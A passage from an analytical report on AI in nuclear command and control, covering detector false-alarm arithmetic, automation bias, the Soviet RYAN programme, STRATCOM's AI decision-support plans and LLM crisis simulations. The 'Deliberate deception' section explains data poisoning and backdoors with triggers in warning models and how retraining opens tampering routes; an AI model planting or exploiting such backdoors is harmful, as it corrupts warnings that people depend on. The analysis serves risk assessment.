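### How much one alert proves

Even a very accurate detector will mostly give false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual system. Suppose that:

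- one in 100,000 events that trigger the system is a real attack;
- the detector raises an alert for 99 per cent of real attacks;
- it also raises an alert for 0.1 per cent of all other events.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert means an attack:

P(attack | alert) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Ten million triggering events would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms among the other events, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts, or about 1 per cent, would be real.

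The alert is still informative, since it raises the estimated probability of an attack about a thousandfold. But an officer who hears that the detector is "99 per cent accurate" could easily conclude that an attack is 99 per cent likely.

A second sensor of equal quality, with errors independent of the first sensor's, would wrongly confirm only 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 false alarms, or 10. Both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 real attacks, so about 91 per cent of the 108 double alerts would be real. Making the first sensor ten times less prone to false alarms, without adding a second, would raise the share of alerts that are real to only about 9 per cent.

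The improvement depends almost entirely on how often the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes. The other figures in the table stay the same, including the 98 real attacks that both sensors detect.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alerts | Chance that a double alert means an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | about 91% |
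| 1% | 100 | about 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 9% |
| 100% (the same fault) | 10,000 | about 1% |

If both sensors share the same fault, the second alert adds no information. If the second sensor repeats even one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, an alert from both has at most an even chance of being correct.

Models that learn from the same data are likely to share errors. If the training recordings contain no example of a particular cloud reflection, two models may both mistake it for a plume, even if different companies wrote their algorithms. A wrongly labelled event could also mislead both in the same way. Separate accuracy scores would not reveal these shared errors. Engineers would need to run both models on the same recordings and count how often they make the same mistake. Warning satellites produce thousands of false tracks a month, so this test is feasible for ordinary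 faults, although nobody can run it for the conditions of a nuclear war.

When fusion software combines satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into one confidence score, an officer may not be able to tell whether the sources agreed. The software could also count one observation twice if an analyst based an intelligence report on the satellite data. Showing the separate readings next to the combined score would be safer.

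Even if a double alert had a 91 per cent chance of being real, about one in eleven would be false. False alerts are most dangerous for a state that plans to launch on warning. Lin notes that giving up silo-based missiles would reduce the risk from mistaken warnings, because nobody would feel pressed to launch them before an attack destroyed them.

### Deliberate deception

The calculation also assumes that errors happen by chance, but an adversary can try to cause them. *Spoofing* means giving a sensor a false signal, such as one from a decoy that resembles the real object. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong output. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone corrupts the model's training data. It can leave a *backdoor*, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

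The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that such attacks could distort early-warning analysis and, because large models are opaque, spread unnoticed. An adversary planning a strike would presumably want to hide its missiles. It would have less reason to fake a missile attack and risk retaliation, but a third party that wanted two rivals to fight might want to fake one.

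Using two models gives little protection against poisoned data if both were trained on the same data. Northrop's filter has to be retrained on new weapons to stay useful, but each new batch of examples gives someone another opportunity to tamper with it. Testing a retrained model on data from old launches would catch many accidental faults, but might well miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in that data.

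### How people respond to a detector

People can also trust a detection model too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

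After answering, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers also randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In control rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers about 23 per cent of the time when they received advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rates include people who correctly accepted good advice, so they measure reliance and are weaker evidence of over-trust.

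A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates good advice from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer for themselves, members of the public abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of the trials counted, against 3.9 per cent for cadets. Those trials include cases where the AI was right. Counting only cases of wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, gives estimates of about 18 and 8 per cent.

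Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials. The cadets' lower rate of over-trust suggests that training may help, but the study can't establish this because the cadets were volunteers, took part in 2025, three years after the public, and also did better in the practice rounds.

Air defence crews have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. Horowitz and Kahn trace the Patriot shootings of 2003, which killed three people, partly to failures in automated tracking and identification and partly to an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. In *AI Safety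 and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also draw on Army and Navy air defence, and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

The experiments probably don't show how often a missile-warning crew would be misled. Crews have training, procedures and other sensors to consult, while survey participants had a few seconds and nothing at stake. But the simulated adviser was often wrong, and a real detector would usually be right. Earlier research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Their experiment also could not test cases where a person does nothing because the machine failed to raise an alert, which could happen if a filter hid tracks.

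### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

Some uses of detection could increase nuclear danger even if the model never made a mistake. States put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a first strike. The surviving missiles provide a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after an attack, which gives the enemy a strong reason not to attack.

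Lin argues that AI combined with advanced sensors could make submarines easier to locate and a disarming first strike more tempting. The Federation of American Scientists says more generally that tracking another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race if that country came to doubt its ability to retaliate. That country might also disperse its weapons earlier in a crisis or plan to launch them sooner. Paul Scharre gives finding and following a mobile missile launcher as an example of a sensible use of AI, but this use could contribute to the problem because AI is good at it.

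Tracking would have to be extremely good to make a large force vulnerable. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers in a large force is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and on average five would survive. For a force of four submarines, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. States with only a few submarines at sea are therefore more vulnerable to better tracking. They may also react to what they think an adversary can do, since they can't inspect its software.

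The proposed line would permit all of this, because finding a submarine or a launcher is sensing. Limiting it would require a separate rule about what states may track, and Lin doubts that states could verify such an agreement.

### A launch is not necessarily an attack

Even a perfect missile detector could not establish the purpose of a launch. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket was real, but it carried scientific instruments. Norway had given diplomatic notice of the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crew. A better classifier might have recognised the type of rocket, but the crew would still have needed Norway's message to be sure of its purpose.

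A second sensor helps much less in such a case. An infrared satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a test launch, so their agreement rules out a sensor fault without showing that anyone is attacking. In the illustrative calculation, harmless launches would be a shared cause of false attack warnings, as in the lower rows of the table.

Sensors can still supply some of the missing information. A trajectory towards an empty stretch of ocean suggests a test, while hundreds of missiles heading for silos and command posts would leave little doubt that an attack was under way. Cases between these extremes are harder to judge, such as one or two missiles launched during a conventional war, perhaps with an uncertain target. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack.

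Engineers could give a model some of that context, including mobilisation reports, diplomatic messages and the adversary's past behaviour. The model would then be estimating the adversary's intent, as Soviet intelligence tried to do with computers in the 1980s. Launch records would be of little use for checking that estimate.

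## The Soviet RYAN programme and computed warnings of attack

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They called it RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when they added the word for "surprise". The name also referred to a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, had built in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American strength. The search and the model were both meant to judge whether an enemy intended to attack. They did not write options for a leader, so the proposed line between data processing and generative decision support, read literally, would have allowed both as data processing.

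*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) is the fullest public account of the model. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it qualifies much of its description of the model with "reportedly", and censors removed many of its sources before the report's release in 2015. KGB and East German files show the search for signs of attack in more detail. They include a KGB directive from February 1983, but the detailed catalogue of signs dates from 1984.

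### What officers had to look for

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) catalogues these signs. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, an introduction to the East German files, gives the total as 292. A few, such as crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft not normally on alert, would have been alarming in any circumstances, but many others had everyday explanations.

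| Area | A sign in the catalogue | An ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute |
| Military | Bans on leave for troops | A large exercise |
| Intelligence services | Closer surveillance of Soviet officials | A recent spy case |
| Civil defence | A mass campaign for blood donors | A shortage in hospitals |
| Economic | Mass slaughter of livestock and storage of the meat | Expensive animal feed |

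With so many signs to watch, officers would nearly always find something. Suppose each of the 292 signs had a one-in-twenty chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons. About 15 would then appear in an average fortnight even if nobody was planning an attack. The number would rise during a political crisis, because officials cancel holidays, work late and consult their allies whether they are planning a war or trying to avoid one. Because these signs share a cause, ten of them together would be much weaker evidence than ten independent signs, just as two sensors with a shared fault are little better than one.

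The catalogue was also unclear about how to treat innocent explanations. Under some entries, officers were to disregard unusual staff work if it was part of a large NATO exercise. Another entry listed troops kept at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", and according to the entry on museum closures, repair work might also be a pretext. An officer who learned of an exercise could therefore treat it as reassuring or as a sign of concealment.

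A sign is evidence of a coming attack only to the extent that it is more common before attacks than at other times. By keeping careful records, the KGB could have estimated how often each sign appeared in peacetime, but not how often it appeared before a surprise nuclear attack, because no attack of this kind had ever happened.

KGB experts understood part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records an August 1984 discussion between Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, and his East German counterparts. Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of signs and wanted to keep only those indispensable to an attack. He also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not require all the listed preparations. A lack of signs therefore gave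 little reassurance, even though any signs that did appear could still cause alarm.

### A single score for Soviet strength

The KGB put the computer model, which served a different purpose from the catalogue, into service in 1979. The agency had reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic factors. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

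The model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70. Some in the KGB initially hoped that technological progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it had reportedly fallen to 45. The Board gives no earlier scores, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence in the Board's report, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks. This is weak evidence of an actual policy, because the Board found no sign that the Politburo had contingency plans based on the model, and thought the model had no link to military operational plans. The Politburo reportedly received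 monthly reports from the model, but the Board could not tell how much they influenced decisions.

It is also uncertain whether the model belonged to the KGB. The Board says it did, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Oleg Gordievsky said there was a computer in the Ministry of Defence. Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, is a major source for the whole episode.

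It is also unclear whether reports about car parks and blood drives affected the score. The Board says a story about blood donors entered "the data base", but does not show that the model used it to calculate Soviet strength. In August 1984, Wolf still listed the development of computer systems for assessing the situation as a topic for future talks. Perhaps there were two systems, or the model was less finished than the Board believed.

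Whatever its exact form, a model of this kind depends heavily on its weights. Suppose that Soviet military power was 80 per cent of the American level and Soviet economic power 30 per cent. These figures are invented, since the real weights are not public. If *w* is the weight on military power, then:

score = 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*)

A weight of 0.6 gives a score of 60, which the KGB's experts considered safe. A weight of 0.3 gives 45, and a weight of 0.2 gives 40, the critical threshold. The same facts about the two countries could therefore produce a safe score or a critical one, depending on the weight.

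The KGB reportedly chose factors for the model that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Industrial output matters in a long conventional war, but it is a poor guide to whether an American president would start a nuclear one. Analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model's 40,000 elements could be used to calculate how close the United States was to that superiority, but not to test the assumption.

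The score had already fallen well below 60 without an American attack. This did not refute the model, because its experts had claimed only that weakness might tempt the United States to attack, and they could always say that it had not done so yet. The Board thought the leaders might have found a calculated result especially convincing because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A score of 45 looks like a measurement, but readers cannot tell from the number how much of it came from the choice of weights.

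### How the reporting system rewarded alarm

The reports from abroad also had problems. Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told a KGB conference in 1981 that an American first strike was possible. He ordered a special institute to have collection requirements ready by November, despite its requests for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced badly conceived requirements.

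In February 1983 Moscow told KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. A record of uneventful fortnights would have helped analysts recognise an unusual one, but the Board found that officers in London often missed the deadline and tried to satisfy Moscow with whatever evidence they could find. None of the London political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

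In March 1984 the KGB's London station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. Moscow praised the station for its report on blood donors. KGB field reports usually omitted specific sources, so an analyst at headquarters might not have known whether a warning came from an agent or a news report. The Board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which then made them more anxious.

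Soviet behaviour could also have produced some of the signs directly. The catalogue listed closer surveillance of Soviet officials and expulsions of Soviet staff as warnings, and a KGB station could easily have provoked both by sending out more officers to look for war preparations.

### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after the Soviet satellite false alarm, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces had invaded several European countries and used chemical weapons in West Germany. NATO also tested new release procedures and simulated moving its forces through the successive stages of alert that earlier versions had skipped.

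The Board reports an unusual Soviet response. Air units suspended all but intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. Some aircraft were on 30 minutes' notice around the clock. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the heightened alert and advised against raising American readiness to match.

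Some historians think Able Archer was one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. Nate Jones argues that Soviet leaders feared the exercise could be a real attack, and Marc Ambinder writes that they prepared to strike first. The Board had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge", and US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations by the Warsaw Pact. In a 1997 study for the CIA, Benjamin Fischer also judged that the broader Soviet fears of those years were probably genuine, but he noted that there was little evidence about Able Archer itself.

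Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, concludes that Soviet-bloc observers watched the Able Archer exercise fairly calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Other historians, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that war was close. Miles points out that the historians who use Eastern archives most tend to be the most sceptical. Soviet memoirs don't mention Able Archer, although they discuss other crises, including the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September. In July 1981, two months after warning the KGB of a possible first strike, Andropov told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

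The sceptics have the stronger argument that Soviet leaders were not about to launch a pre-emptive strike, because nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that the leaders considered one. The sceptics' argument that the Soviet military was not alarmed is weaker, because air force commanders could have put units on alert without the Politburo coming close to deciding on war, and historians have never had general access to the KGB's archives.

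RYAN played a smaller part in the events of that week than many accounts suggest. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked its stations in Western Europe to report on increased alert at American bases, and Gordievsky connected this request with RYAN. But Soviet air units had suspended flights on 4 November, so the replies cannot have caused the Soviet alert. Earlier RYAN reports might have contributed to it, but none of the KGB documents that Gordievsky smuggled out directly links the programme to the exercise. No public document shows that anyone consulted the computer's score during the exercise.

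Much of the most striking evidence about RYAN also dates from after November 1983. The London cables about cruise missiles were sent in March 1984. According to Wolf, the KGB created a central RYAN division only that July, with 50 of the 300 posts planned for the whole programme, and was still revising its list of signs. The record shows that the programme consumed a great deal of effort and gave Soviet leaders misleading evidence about an enemy's intentions, but it does not show that RYAN nearly started a war.

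### Detecting an event and inferring intent

The KGB model may have been right about Soviet vulnerability. The Board cites American simulations designed to approximate the model, and it believed that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their objectives required. The error was to infer American intentions from American capability, and more accurate data on missiles would not have corrected it.

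Shapkin drew a similar distinction when he told the East Germans that military intelligence had to monitor the readiness of enemy forces, while foreign intelligence had to detect a political decision to attack. Ideally, foreign intelligence would obtain enemy documents about such a decision, and it would use the list of signs only where it could not.

Modern machine learning could do part of RYAN's work much better. A model could learn how many cars normally park at a government building and flag an exceptional evening, without a human observer's incentive to please superiors. But an unusual event need not be a hostile one. Able Archer in 1983 differed from earlier exercises, so a good detector would have correctly flagged it, even though NATO had no intention of attacking. To turn that flag into a probability of attack, engineers would need records of what happens before nuclear attacks,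 or assumptions in their place. Modern models that forecast an adversary's reactions have the same difficulty.

The proposed line between sensing and generative decision support makes RYAN look safer than it was, because people call both detecting an event and estimating intent "pattern detection". If the line exists because people can check a detection but not a generated option, then an estimate of intent belongs with the options, even when it is a single number computed from sensor data. Someone still has to judge intent, but having people in the system did not solve the problem in London, where Soviet officers doubted the threat and sent alarming reports anyway.

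The Board recommended that American intelligence analysts set out each major interpretation of the evidence, with its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. That would be more useful to a leader than a single score, but it is incomplete for warnings of attack because it leaves out the risk of wrongly believing them. Shapkin said that the KGB had concentrated on a surprise missile attack because it was the most dangerous way for a war to begin, and focusing on the danger of missing a threat encourages that choice. A leader deciding whether to launch first would also need to consider that acting on a false warning could start a nuclear war that nobody had planned.

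## US Strategic Command's plans for AI decision support

The Soviet RYAN model reportedly produced only a score, leaving political leaders to decide how to respond. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces and writes their war plans, wants AI to help prepare the response. Since 2024 its commanders have said that AI should help staff give the President options faster, but they have been much less clear about whether AI would write any of those options.

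### What General Cotton wanted

General Anthony Cotton led US Strategic Command from December 2022 to December 2025. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), he announced that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations where time is short. He added that AI must never make the decisions itself.

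Much of Cotton's speech was about data. He said the command still struggled to use all its data because records came in different formats and new systems took a long time to get security approval. He wanted staff to stop entering data by hand wherever possible. Common formats and automatic links between databases would fix much of this, and neither requires a generative model.

Cotton also called for research on the "cascading effects of AI models" and on AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. For example, one model might miscount aircraft in a satellite image, a second program might plan against the wrong number, and a third might recommend that plan. Earlier that year, speakers at the command's annual symposium worried that poor training data in decision-support systems could lead to escalatory decisions, according to *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* (2024) by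 IGCC, a University of California research institute.

Some people took the October speech to mean that Cotton wanted AI to decide on nuclear use. He rejected that interpretation at CSIS in November, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports. He also said that if a president told him what the country needed to do, he wanted to ask for "a couple of minutes" and return with options, rather than take a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes these remarks at length.

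His examples were going through surveillance data faster and knowing the status of his own forces. The proposed line between data processing and generative decision support would allow both. He also wanted AI for "planning efforts", which he distinguished from decision-making, but the line would rule out much of that use.

His time target suggests he meant more than faster data. Suppose staff spend 90 minutes of a two-hour job collecting information and 30 minutes planning. Even if AI made the collection instant, the President would still wait half an hour. Taken literally, an answer in a couple of minutes would require software to do most of the planning too, though that software wouldn't have to be generative.

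Cotton's written testimony to the Senate in March 2025 was the command's first annual posture statement with a section on AI in NC3, according to Saltini and colleagues. In their summary, he called AI "central" to modernising the system, for processing data, sharing it with allies and improving decision support, and left the final judgement to humans. They also infer from his testimony and other public hints that AI will recommend courses of action within moments.

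The same month, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3 at a conference that TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order when an enemy may have compromised some channels. He said a human operator could not work this out among a hundred signals. AI would be used this way only after the President had made a choice, so it couldn't influence that choice, and the crew could still check the order using authentication codes. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot cyber threats.

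Neuman said a human should stay in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the output was right. But a person who sees only the same corrupted data can't tell either, so the safeguard he described would need a second source of information, as in missile warning.

### Admiral Correll's statements and the systems in service

Admiral Richard Correll took command of US Strategic Command on 5 December 2025. He spoke of using "data advantage, for decision advantage". *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) describes his focus on technology as a continuation of Cotton's.

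Correll was somewhat more specific at an intelligence conference in Florida in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, and that decision-support and wargaming tools could quickly model missions to suit leaders' objectives. Modeling a mission means estimating what an option would do, so this probably goes beyond data processing. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use.

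At the command's symposium that month, Correll said the Pentagon was integrating AI, among other things, while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers. He argued that military success will depend on integration and not on innovation alone (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). Researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, which published the primer by Saltini and colleagues, went to the symposium to discuss early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

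The command has also invited companies and universities to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, which is still far from deploying a tool in a command post. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Northrop Grumman manager Chris Adams says he expects engineers to replace NC3's many systems carefully and in stages.

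The public statements therefore describe capabilities at very different stages.

| Capability | Public status | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating missile tracks, reporting the readiness of forces and composing launch orders | In service, though not necessarily with AI | Saltini and colleagues |
| AI-enabled decision-support tools | In development in October 2024 | Cotton |
| AI that sorts surveillance data and tracks the status of forces | An aim | Cotton |
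| AI that quickly models missions | Something AI could provide | Correll |
| AI that continuously generates and reorders strike options | An outside inference | Saltini and colleagues |

None of these commanders is reported to have identified an AI system in service that writes nuclear options. There is little public evidence even for the claim that conventional software already presents options to leaders. For that claim, Saltini and colleagues cite a web page from a Pentagon group that works on physical security, and their source for "what-if" planning tools dates from 2000. They also infer that a new Navy data link will include AI, although its manufacturer doesn't mention any.

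### How planners build an option

The Pentagon's policy office leads the work of turning the President's objectives into guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, and Strategic Command writes nuclear plans that follow this guidance. Correll described this division of work in written answers before his confirmation, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

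For each objective, planners choose targets from a database and assign weapons that can reach them. They then work out the timing and routes. A warhead that arrives just after a nearby explosion may fly into the debris and fail, and a bomber must avoid both enemy defences and explosions from its own side's missiles.

Planners also estimate the chance that each weapon will destroy its target. The usual calculation multiplies four probabilities:

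P(target destroyed) = P(weapon survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(weapon gets through defences) × P(target destroyed if weapon arrives)

American planners have used computers for this kind of work since the first integrated war plan of the early 1960s.

*Adaptive planning* means changing a prepared option, or building a new one, as circumstances change. Saltini and colleagues write that older software relied on fixed flight profiles and preset logistics. They describe a newer approach in which the system updates target priorities as intelligence arrives and assesses whether to reassign a target to a different submarine or aircraft. Officers would see the data behind each priority and could override it. After a strike, the system would use satellite images of the damage to update the priorities again.

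Conventional planning software needs someone to define the problem by listing the targets, the available weapons and a measure of success. A language model could take a question in ordinary English and read reports that nobody had entered in the database. It could also suggest an option outside the planners' definition of the problem, and draft the explanation for the President.

### One request, step by step

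Suppose an attack has closed a bomber base and the President asks, "Which options remain if we lose this base?" The plan contains three options. The first uses only submarines. The second covers 12 targets, eight with submarines and four with bombers from the base. The third uses only bombers from that base. The figures in this example are invented.

A language model that receives the question first has to translate it into a database query. "Lose" could mean that the runway is unusable or that the aircraft are gone. A wrong translation would produce a correct answer to a different question, so the system should show the planner the query before running it.

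Retrieval finds every part of the plan that depends on the base. The first option is intact, the second has four uncovered targets, and the third is no longer possible. A planner can check these results against the plan and the latest readiness reports. The most likely error is an outdated record, because the bombers may have taken off before the attack. The proposed line would allow AI to be used for retrieval.

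Planners can calculate whether submarine missiles could cover the four targets. Suppose each missile has a 90 per cent chance of working, a 95 per cent chance of getting through defences, and an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target if it arrives. If the submarines are safe at sea, one missile's chance of destroying its target is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68 per cent. Firing two missiles at the same target would raise this to about 90 per cent if their failures are independent, but to less if they share a design fault.

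Another program can repeat the arithmetic, and test flights support the reliability figure. The chance that a weapon will get through defences is much harder to check, because no one has used it against the real defences in a war. By most definitions, this kind of calculation is data processing rather than generative decision support, but some of its inputs are estimates that no one can test.

**Optimisation** chooses how to use the missiles. Suppose that only six are available. If target *i* has value *v*ᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ missiles, each with a success chance *p* of 0.684, the program looks for the assignment with the highest score:

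score = Σ *v*ᵢ[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*ᵢ], where the *n*ᵢ add up to no more than 6

The best assignment depends on how much each target is worth.

| Missiles for each target | Score if every target is worth 1 | Score if the first three are worth 5 and the fourth is worth 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.17 | 13.1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2.70 | 13.5 |

The program covers all four targets when the values are equal, but leaves one uncovered with the second set of values. A planner can verify that the chosen assignment has the highest score, and could do so just as easily if a language model had proposed it. No calculation can show that the values were right. Like the weights in the RYAN model, they are a judgement, in this case about the purpose of the strike.

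Ranking puts the surviving options in order. Anyone can check a list sorted by arrival time or by the number of missiles left in reserve, but a list sorted by overall merit is harder to check. Correll told the Senate in written answers that advice on using strategic forces should consider the President's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them or not, and the effects on American and allied interests. A database can supply the posture of the forces, but the other factors require judgement.

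A language model could generate an option that was not in the plan, such as hitting one isolated radar site with a conventional missile, on the grounds that this would show resolve and give the other side a reason to stop. Planners could check the missile's range and the radar's location in minutes, but not the predicted reaction. The suggestion might still be useful, because a conventional option could prevent nuclear use altogether if the original plan held only nuclear ones.

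Read literally, the proposed line would bar AI from optimisation, because a new assignment of missiles is a changed option. It might even bar AI from retrieval, since a list of uncovered targets helps planners develop options. That seems too strict, especially as conventional software could produce the same list without breaking the rule. If the line is meant to depend on what people can check, it would permit some optimisation and ranking. AI would be allowed to solve a problem whose values people have set, but not to set those values or predict how an adversary will react.

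A final approval does not replace these earlier checks. In the example, a president who approves the second assignment may never learn that a different set of values would have covered the fourth target. Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar point about military AI in general in *Synthesized Command & Control*, arguing that it is far too late by the time an AI prompts a person to approve a strike.

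### Whether faster options give leaders more time

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Cotton said in an October 2024 speech that AI could give leaders more "decision space". The command's transcript of the speech doesn't include that phrase, but in it he promises "faster and better decisions". Giving leaders more time to decide is a different goal from helping them decide faster, and a tool that helps with one could work against the other.

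When missiles are incoming, their flight time largely sets the President's deadline, and TWZ notes that many options are viable only within certain windows. The President already has the prepared options. A new option could be used if it took two minutes to build, but not if it took two hours. Faster planning would therefore give the President more options without extending the deadline, and considering an extra option would take some of the remaining time.

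In a slower crisis, leaders have more control over the deadline. If a leader has to act within six hours and staff need two hours to prepare options, the leader has four hours to consider them. If AI cuts preparation to six minutes, the leader has almost six hours.

But suppose everyone now expects an answer within three hours because the options are ready so soon. The leader then has 2.9 hours, which is less than before. Faster preparation gives the leader more time only if the deadline moves earlier by less than the preparation time saved.

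In August 2026 Correll warned that adversaries' AI might speed up targeting and shorten the time for decisions, raising the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). An adversary could say the same about American AI. If each side knows that the other can produce a strike option in minutes, each has more reason to fear the consequences of waiting. Writing about military AI generally, INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, argues that systems that put options in order and speed up commitment can leave fewer opportunities for political intervention, although it also sees a military advantage in this.

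The best argument for speed is that a leader could ask more questions. If staff took two hours to prepare each set of options, a president with six hours to decide would see at most three sets, the last of them at the deadline. If each set took a few minutes, the president could reject the first, ask why it contained no conventional strike, and still have hours to consider the reply. That would be a large improvement if people could check each new set as quickly as the software produced it. If planners needed an hour to check each one, they would lose most of the time saved or stop checking.

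Faster retrieval and calculation are the safer improvements because people can check many of the results quickly. They could give a leader more time in a slow crisis if the government kept to the original deadline. Cotton doesn't explain in his speech how the government would do that. It could, for example, hold a scheduled meeting at its original time even when the options are ready early, unless an attack has begun.

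## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that helped staff prepare nuclear options faster would be of little use if its recommendations were reckless or changed each time someone asked. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models behave in simulated crises. Most headlines about these experiments concern how often the models used nuclear weapons, but if a model is to serve as an adviser, how much its answers vary between runs and with small changes in the question may matter more.

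### The first tests

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries over 14 days, with a single language model playing all eight in each run. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences, which the countries read before acting again. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran every combination ten times.

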